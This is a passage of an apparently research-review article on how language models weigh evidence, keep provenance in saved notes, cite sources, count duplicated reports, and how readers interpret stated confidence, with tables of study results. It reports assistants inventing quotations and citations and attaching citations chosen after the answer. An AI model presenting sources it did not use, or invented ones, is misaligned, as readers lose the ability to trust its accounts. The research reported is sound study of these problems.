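For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so the weight is 16 × *a*/*S*, or 64. If the old and new tosses influence a model equally, the weight is 16. A model that pulls all its estimates towards 0.5 shrinks *a* and *S* by the same factor, so the weight doesn't change.

Across the nine models, the weight given to 64 tosses ranged from 20 to 53 when they were presented as a record and from 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. The correct weight is 64 in every case. The table gives the weights for five of the larger models.

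| | Record (next 100 tosses) | Summary (next 100 tosses) | Record (next toss) | Summary (next toss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The errors also went in both directions, so a developer can't correct them with a fixed adjustment. In a simpler comparison, the researchers picked records and summaries that had led to almost the same estimate and added the same 16 tosses to each. In five of the six models they tested this way, one estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other.

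The problem nearly disappeared when models reasoned in writing first. Three of them wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. For these models, 64 tosses then had the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no internal tally of evidence and must work out its weight each time from the text in view.

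Of the three proprietary models also tested, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the summary and the record each a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Claude's reasoning can't be switched off, which may explain its result.

A model can therefore state its evidence correctly without using it correctly. Qwen3.5-397B could copy "64 tosses" from the summary into a true statement of its evidence while weighing them as if there were only nine. If it also gave a confidence number, readers would wrongly assume that the number reflected all 64. The results suggest that a model should list and count its sources before it chooses a confidence number.

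For a recalled claim, there is no text to count. If the proposed explanation is right, a model may be unable to tell whether one training document or a thousand lay behind the claim. But this is a guess, because Li and colleagues tested only evidence in the prompt. Coin tosses are also independent and equally informative, whereas web pages copy one another and vary in quality, so nobody can calculate the correct weight of "two agency pages". The researchers measured how far estimates moved but did not ask the models to describe their evidence.

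### When saved notes lose the source

Many assistants save short notes from a conversation and load them into later ones. A claim from such a note counts as retrieved because its text is in the model's context, but the note may not include where the claim came from. For example, a model could recall the figure of 48 million in March and save it without a source. If it cited its notes for the figure in June, the citation would be accurate, but a guess from memory would look like something the model had looked up.

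In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with seven sets of note-writing instructions, most adapted from existing memory products. They wrote pairs of conversations in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source the user had never endorsed, such as a third party's report. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, some notes gave an unendorsed claim more authority than its source justified, for example by recording it as a fact about the user.

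On average this happened in only 18% of cases, mainly because the notes usually left the claim out. When the researchers required the notes to keep the claim, the rate rose to 56%. When they also told the models to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement, the rate fell to 10%, even though the notes kept the claim about as often.

Notes can also leave out how old a claim is. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested a case in which a user correctly mentioned that a colleague, Alice, had become an administrator. She later lost the role, but the memory software never received the conversation that mentioned this. Two memory products stored the promotion as a plain fact, with nothing to show that it might be out of date. A model that decided on access requests then approved every request that Alice's real role didn't allow.

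A small change of wording can remove a clue. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, found that models often changed "I am working at Corvida" to "The user works at Corvida", which no longer suggests that the job may be temporary. In 210 of 381 matched pairs, the model dropped the "is working" form but kept the "works" form, and in no pair did it do the reverse.

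Labelling the source helps it survive when a note is compressed. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) compared notes that had separate fields for source and certainty with notes that put the same information in brackets. When compressing the notes to a tight length limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the qualification in 30% of the labelled notes and 14% of the bracketed ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56% and 41%. Even with labels, Haiku lost most of the qualifications, sometimes along with the claim.

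*When Interpretations Persist* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar format on an assistant that follows a person's gaze in video. When the assistant had misjudged earlier events, free-form notes about those events turned a later correct answer into a wrong one 13.7% of the time, compared with 6.0% for notes that separated what the assistant had observed, what it had inferred and what it was unsure of. When the earlier judgements were right, the separated notes helped nearly as much as the free-form ones.

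### How old is recalled knowledge?

Most developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training text ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past it. The release date is a firmer limit, unless the developer adds newer information to the model's standing instructions.

What models say about their own training cutoffs is unreliable. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), a model may give too early a date and still invent details about events long after its training ended. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) mentions a case in which Google's Nano Banana treated December 2024 as the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

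Models can also misjudge whether they know a particular fact. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares what models claimed to know about 2,226 dated facts with how often they answered correctly. Some models claimed to know less than they did, and others more. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test on notable world events, accuracy fell and refusals rose for events from 2023 to 2025, the period that includes the models' cutoffs. Refusing is sensible for events after the cutoff, but Sabiá-3 also refused unusually often when asked about earlier events.

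Readers can't infer the age of a claim from a model's training cutoff, even if the cutoff is accurate. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates stale answers from invented ones, and a recently trained model can still give a stale answer. For example, a model could recall the 2011 figure of 48 million and truthfully add, "My training data runs to mid-2025". The reader would then mistake a 14-year-old estimate for a recent one.

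## Do the sources a model cites support its claims, and can they be counted?

A chatbot's citations can mislead in four ways:

- The source doesn't exist. For example, a chatbot might cite a 2023 CDC report that revised the figure of 48 million, although CDC never published one.
- The source exists but doesn't support the claim. In May 2025 ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope, a month after his death, and cited the Wikipedia article on Yle, a Finnish broadcaster.
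- The source supports the claim, but the model didn't use it. A model could recall the figure of 48 million, then cite CDC's page because it gives the same number.
- The model used the source, but the source is outdated or unreliable. Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.

The Pope and bird flu answers come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC. When asked in the same study whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio programme as fact, altered a quotation from it, and linked to a newspaper's video that contained none of this.

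Invented sources are mainly a problem when a model cites from memory. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, mention earlier findings that commercial models made up between 11% and 57% of their citations. In their own test, where the models searched the web, at least 94% of the links worked for every proprietary model. Some of the dead links were probably not invented, because the test also counted links to paywalled and deleted pages as dead.

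### How researchers measure citation support

Researchers measure citation support by splitting an answer into claims, pairing each claim with the page or passage it cites, and having a person or a model judge whether the source supports the claim. They usually report two scores. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations support, counting only claims that need a source. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

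Suppose an answer makes eight factual claims. Two have no citation, three have one each and three have two each, which makes nine citations. The judge decides that five of the claims have the support they need, and that six of the nine citations support their claims.

citation recall = 5 / 8 = 63%

citation precision = 6 / 9 = 67%

A model that cited only its safest claim, correctly, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 13%.

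The scores also depend on how strict the judge is. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, includes instructions to count a citation as relevant if it supports some of the claim's key points. Onweller and colleagues had their judge check the facts, numbers and dates, and fail a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain. If a model wrote that 48 million Americans got food poisoning in 2024 and cited the CDC's page, the lenient judge might pass the claim because the number matches, but the strict judge should fail it because the page gives an annual estimate from 2011.

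Automatic checkers also make mistakes. For one of the models that Abbas and colleagues tested, the checker gave claims that contradicted the cited passages higher support ratings, on average, than claims taken from those passages.

### Rates for search assistants and research agents

According to Abbas and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that cited sources fully supported only about half of the sentences written by AI search engines. Later systems search far more widely and write longer reports, but unsupported claims are still common.

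Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web and write a report with links. A program extracted each sentence and its links, fetched the pages and passed them to a judging model. The researchers checked 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
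|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who only glances at the linked pages would therefore think these reports are much better than they are. The newest models in the test date from early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

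More searching made the citations worse. With a limit of two tool calls, such as searches, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, the figures fell to 17% and 58%, although the links still worked and the pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they combine many pages. This is a problem for provenance statements, because a reader would trust an answer more after seeing "I checked 60 pages".

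These rates may make the models look worse than they are. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, so a model could fail on claims it never meant to attribute to that page. Each model also seems to have answered only 30 of the 130 questions the researchers drew on, since every model's share of questions with a properly cited report is a multiple of one-thirtieth.

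Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, so much of the gap between their results and these probably comes from the scoring and how each system searched. The paper also cites a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity, an AI search engine, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. That benchmark penalises errors most heavily in medicine and law.

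Medical sources can fail to support a claim in a less obvious way, by being about the wrong patients. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a claim about the drug olaparib as part of a first treatment for ovarian cancer, then showed it a positive result from patients whose cancer had returned. GPT-5.5 correctly set the result aside, and did the same with mismatched evidence on two other treatments. So it could tell whether a source fitted a claim when given a few short passages, but this doesn't show how well it would cite sources in a long medical answer.

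The EBU study is the most detailed on news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of four assistants gave in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. This category is broader than citation support because it includes answers with no sources. The prompts also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's content where possible, which may have led the assistants to credit it falsely.

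Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity altered one quotation and apparently invented two others, all with links to real BBC articles. In the BBC's part of the study, however, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

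A 2026 study by Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how often source selection was the problem.

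### Citations attached after the answer

A citation is faithful if the source supports the claim and the model used the source to produce that claim. Researchers can test this by planting a misleading clue and checking whether the citation changes. In an early test, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) took statements from a model's answers and inserted them into random documents. The model then cited those documents in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%.

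Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a more controlled version with a 7-billion-parameter model that answered questions from five passages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

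The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and for 3% on a fourth set that used other web pages. Three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model did no better. Their training had rewarded correct final answers, which did not encourage citing the passage they had used. The test could detect a change of about seven percentage points, so the training may have had a smaller benefit.

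These experiments show that a model may choose its citation by matching words. They don't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may well have read Ledger's name in the right passage and then cited the wrong one. Abbas and colleagues tested the answer itself by changing the facts in the passages. The two methods measure different problems, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

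An unfaithful citation can still help a reader check a claim. The CDC's page gives the figure of 48 million whether or not the model read it first. But if a model settles on an answer and then looks for pages that support it, it may find some even when the answer is wrong, and it will pass over pages that contradict it. Five citations chosen this way are much weaker evidence than five pages the model read before answering.

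### When five sources are one

The statement "five sources agree" is only as reliable as its citations. If each citation has a 60% chance of supporting the claim, and failures are independent, all five will support it only 8% of the time. Even if they all do, they may repeat the same original source, in which case four of them add no evidence that the claim is true.

Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and many copies would have been outside it. Of the 150 matched pairs they examined more closely, 52 were the same news agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 31 were syndicated articles,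 press releases or other republished material. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages. Removing that text hardly changed the overall share.

Software can find these near-copies, but it is less reliable when someone changes the wording. The researchers' text-matching program caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models. A second program, which checked whether an article added new names, numbers or quotations, caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites. But it caught only 17% of real articles that shared a source with an earlier one, because journalists who rewrite a press release usually add new details. A chatbot therefore can't reliably count independent sources by comparing texts alone. It also has to look for credits, such as the Virginia page's reference to CDC.

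### Do people discount repeated origins?

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 Americans read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same articles, except that all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article.

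Citing four experts raised agreement by 15 points compared with the third group, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. The two-point difference could easily have been due to chance. Participants were good at identifying which experts the articles had cited, so they hadn't simply missed the repetition.

These readers may have been reasonable, because four journalists who rely on one expert may each have checked that the expert is credible. Yousif and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with student essays about a Swedish tax policy, whose writers could not verify anything. Independent sources raised agreement by 12 points and a repeated source by 11. Asking people to identify the sources before they gave their rating did little to reduce the effect. It appeared even when participants had just said that independent agreement was more believable. They did discount repetition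 when the claim was about something a witness could see directly.

In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 Americans judged 60 real claims after reading mock social media posts. Most were equally convinced whether or not the people posting had used separate sources, but some found agreement more convincing when the sources were separate.

### Do models discount repeated origins?

Models can make a similar mistake. Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, along with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. They then asked it which was independent, a later analysis of STRIVE or a report of a separate trial, and it chose correctly all ten times. But when they asked it in a fresh conversation to weigh the later STRIVE analysis as evidence, it counted the analysis as independent confirmation all five times. The same happened with trials of an asthma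 drug and a kidney disease drug.

GPT-5.5 recognised exact duplicates, so it wasn't just counting documents. In two further cases it made the mistake in four out of five attempts. When the researchers labelled each report with its trial and told the model to group the reports by trial, it stopped making the mistake and still gave credit to the independent trial. The same instruction didn't help two smaller models. The test covered only five medical topics, but a chatbot could easily copy the remedy. In the food-poisoning example, it would then report "two pages, one estimate, from 2011".

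Metales and colleagues tested how far copies can lead models to accept false claims. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge to draw on. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
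| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

A model that ignored copies would accept a claim about as often after seeing three copies of a report as after seeing one. The two small models were far from this. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer, since its acceptance rate rose only from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance. But it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. Different wording is poor evidence that reports are independent, since anyone can have a model rewrite a story.

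The note about a shared source made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject too many claims. It accepted none of them, although it had accepted 64% based on a single report, and it rejected true claims in the same way. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as a reason to count three reports as one. Removing the copies worked better. In a simulated news stream, showing the models only one report from each group of copies lowered their acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points, and of true claims by about 4 points at most.

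*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Most of the models in its experiments were sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. So models may partly discount repetition, but not reliably enough for a reader to trust a model's source count without checking it.

### Better and newer sources

If models gave more weight to good sources, an inflated count would matter less. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, with each fact attributed to an invented source. Overall, the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, though these figures measure popularity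 rather than accuracy.

Repetition could override these preferences. When a claim from a social media account appeared twice, the models favoured it over a conflicting claim from a government agency, even if both copies came from the same account. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. When the claim appeared once with two accounts listed as its sources, the models still favoured the agency's claim. Developers could reduce the problem by showing the model each claim once, with all its sources beside it.

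Tests with real propaganda have had mixed results. In *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, Huo (2026) describes an NPR and NewsGuard test of false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A month later, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported that chatbots were still passing on material from Russian state media under EU sanctions. Both findings can be true, since a chatbot may reject a well-known falsehood and still use the same outlets to answer other questions.

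Models also have trouble giving priority to newer information. Krishna and colleagues mention a 2026 study, *When Facts Change*, in which larger models could explain how the timing of conflicting facts mattered but didn't consistently apply this in their answers. In one answer in the EBU study, Copilot stated both that Francis was the current Pope and that he had died on 21 April 2025.

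## What do readers do with a stated confidence?

People tend to trust a chatbot's answer less when it expresses doubt. But they rarely notice when the stated confidence is wrong, and they interpret the same words differently, so some may take "likely" to mean close to a 50% chance. In many of the experiments, researchers used an invented system or set the confidence by hand, which let them change the confidence while keeping the answer the same.

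### What people assume about a model's accuracy

Most chatbot answers come with an explanation and no confidence number. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how people judge such answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. The 301 participants read real answers to 40 questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all far behind current models, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they computed from its token probabilities and didn't show to participants.

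The study measured two gaps between readers and the model. The calibration gap is how much larger the readers' calibration error was than the model's. The discrimination gap is how much worse the readers were than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
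| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, the calibration gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.16 and the discrimination gap from 0.14 to 0.19. An AUROC of 0.59 is only slightly better than guessing. The models' own scores were typical for factual questions, where *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts most published results between 0.70 and 0.85. So the models' internal confidence contained useful information that their explanations did not convey.

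Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, though the choice of questions probably explains part of this. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the set had an unusually high share of hard ones. GPT-4o got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who correctly expected it to get 85% of trivia questions right in general would still have overestimated its accuracy on this set. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

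Some participants saw explanations that began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". These came in three lengths: long (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), short (a median of 34), and a bare version with only the answer and the statement of confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling whether it was right. Their average AUROC on that judgment was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare version, where 0.5 is chance.

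The opening words also had a strong effect, so Steyvers and colleagues worked out what would happen if those words matched the model's internal confidence (the matched wording in the table). For GPT-3.5, they kept only the cases where "not sure" went with an internal confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" with 65–75%, and "sure" with anything higher. Matching the wording reduced the discrimination gap to between 0.06 and 0.09, and readers of GPT-4o's answers were better calibrated than the model. But no participant used a chatbot that chose its wording this way. The researchers also picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, though other cut-offs generally helped too.

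Matched wording helped participants judge the model better, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most of them didn't know enough to correct an answer they doubted. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### Does a hedge change what people do?

Stated doubt is more useful to people who can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from "AI System A", an invented search engine whose text came from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of its answers were right and four were wrong.

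For two of these groups, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" in half of the answers with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the system | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
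| Gave the right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Right when the system was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Right when the system was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", lowered agreement by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear", had about half as much effect, and that effect could have been due to chance. The difference between the two kinds could also have been due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that first-person hedges work better.

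Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. The hedges seem to have helped by making people more careful in general. When the system was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the group with first-person hedges still answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. The first group also reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

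General caution makes readers more accurate when half of the answers are wrong. First-person hedges raised readers' accuracy by about 8 points on wrong answers and lowered it by about 3 points on right ones. Based on those rough figures, random hedging would do more harm than good if a system were right more than about 70% of the time. To help readers, a more accurate system would have to hedge mainly on its wrong answers.

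People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system, at 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 without hedges and 3.4 with impersonal ones. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of 186 participants thought it had been unable to answer that question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected that the hedges were meant to avoid liability or make the system appear more human.

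### Hedges in other languages

A hedge that works in English may not work in another language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese, all with advanced English. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. They saw only the beginning of an AI's reply to each question, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. Most of the openings came from real models, but the experiment measured only how much people trusted the wording.

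The researchers then estimated how often people would rely on a wrong answer that GPT-4o had worded confidently. They multiplied the share of confident openings that people relied on by the share of GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
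| Estimated reliance on wrong answers | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The second row comes from exam questions rather than geography trivia, so the last row is a projection, not something Rathi and colleagues observed.

When prompted to express its certainty, GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, and 59% of its Japanese expressions of certainty were weak. The extra hedging may not protect Japanese readers, because the bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on one in English. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so they may take a hedge as politeness rather than doubt. Developers therefore can't assume that English hedges will have the same effect when translated.

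Participants relied on answers with a plain opening, such as "The answer is...", even more than on answers with a confident one. When a chatbot leaves out any sign of confidence, readers take the plain statement as a sign that the answer is safe.

### What does "likely" mean?

Readers of the same language also disagree about probability words. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines earlier studies into a list of 115 expressions with the probabilities people attach to them. Averages like these hide differences between readers. Suppose one reader takes "likely" to mean 55% and another takes it to mean 85%. In the earlier grant application example, a wrong figure would take 200 minutes to put right, so the first reader would expect to lose 90 minutes by not checking, and the second would expect to lose 30.

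Van der Bles and colleagues report that interpretations vary substantially from person to person. Each person's interpretation is usually fairly stable, though some studies have found that it shifts with context, such as how common the event is.

Official scales also disagree about what "likely" means. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% to the IPCC and 60–90% to NATO. In Directive 203, the US intelligence standard, it means 55–80%, so a 57% chance is "likely" on that scale but not on the other three.

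Language models and people also differ in how much uncertainty they attach to the same words. Duan and colleagues found that models often use words such as "possible" to express much less uncertainty than people take them to mean, so a reader may doubt an answer more than the model's confidence justifies. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that when models interpret such words, they rank them in much the same order as people do but assign them higher probabilities. For a few models, converting a word to a number and back gave results no better than chance. If a chatbot summarising a report turns "unlikely" into a percentage, the figure may well be too high.

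### What changes when a number stands beside the word?

Readers seldom consult a table of what each word means, so publishing one is only a partial remedy. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. One group saw only the words. The other groups could also see the ranges from Directive 203, either in brackets after the word, in a box that appeared when they pointed at it, or in a table behind a link.

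The researchers scored each response by its overlap with the official range. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5–20%. If a reader answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 points and together cover 19, so the response scores 53%.

The average score was 32% for words alone and 66% with the range in brackets. The pop-up box and the linked table made little difference. Wintle and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Budescu and others that used sentences from climate reports. People opened the linked table only one time in eight, and brackets raised agreement from 27% to 40%, on a somewhat different measure. So even readers who see the intended range often give a different one. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that readers tend to interpret high probabilities as lower than the writer meant and low ones as higher.

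*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words, numbers and both together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers, with or without words, led to better agreement between sender and receiver than words alone, but adding words to numbers brought no further benefit. A chatbot's "likely (75%)" is therefore probably no clearer than "75%".

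*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words communicate an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers do the reverse. "It's likely that these mushrooms are safe" sounds like permission to eat them, while "There is a 75% chance that these mushrooms are safe" sounds like a warning, although all four official scales would call 75% "likely". This also makes words useful for persuasion. In the experiments in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024), people used vague language strategically when they had an incentive to sway the reader.

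### One number or many?

A single number doesn't show which parts of a long answer are doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people, most of them graduates, eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty in one of three forms:

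- A bar with one score for the whole answer.
- A diagram of the reasoning, with a score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it.
- Red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

Participants could open the links in the answer or search the web before they chose yes or no.

| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Individual words |
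|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Gave the right answer | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

The word shading made people agree with the model more, perhaps because the unshaded text around a few red words looked safe. The diagram reduced checking. People opened a link for 32% of questions with the diagram, compared with 56% without any uncertainty display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They didn't agree with the model more often, so they may have studied the diagram instead of looking for outside evidence. The single score had no clear effect on agreement or checking. Both the score and the diagram made people slightly less sure of their own answers. The small differences in accuracy could all be due to chance.

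The scores came from the model, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left them uncalibrated to reflect what current systems might display. More accurate scores could have led to better decisions. The three displays also differed in more than their level of detail. The diagram set out arguments that the other displays didn't, and the word scores came from token probabilities, which partly reflect the choice of wording rather than doubt about the facts. It's unclear how much of the effect came from dividing up the uncertainty and how much from other differences between the displays. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that finer detail makes readers more careful.

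### When the number is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how badly calibrated confidence numbers affect people's decisions. They asked 126 people to identify whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After a first guess, each person saw advice presented as an AI's, with a confidence percentage beside it, then made a final choice. The researchers had programmed the advice, without a real AI, to be right 70% of the time for everyone, but set the average confidence at 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

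| Average stated confidence | Final choices that adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

People got about 65% of these photos right without help, and calibrated confidence numbers would have brought them to roughly 77%, better than they or the AI could do alone. Numbers that were ten points too high or too low removed around 40% of that benefit. People accepted more of the wrong advice when the numbers were too high and rejected more of the right advice when they were too low.

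Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. Most thought the confidence was about right. They had done ten practice photos without learning which answers were correct, and people who ask a chatbot a question usually don't find out either.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told each group whether its AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback during the practice round. About three-quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI recognised the problem, but their decisions did not clearly improve. The gains were 7.0 points with the underconfident AI and 8.0 with the overconfident one, compared with 12.5 with the calibrated one. Ideally, people would have allowed for the error in the percentages and kept using the advice.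 Those with the overconfident AI accepted less of its wrong advice than before, but they also rejected more of its right advice, because they trusted both its answers and its numbers less.

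## What do readers do with sources?
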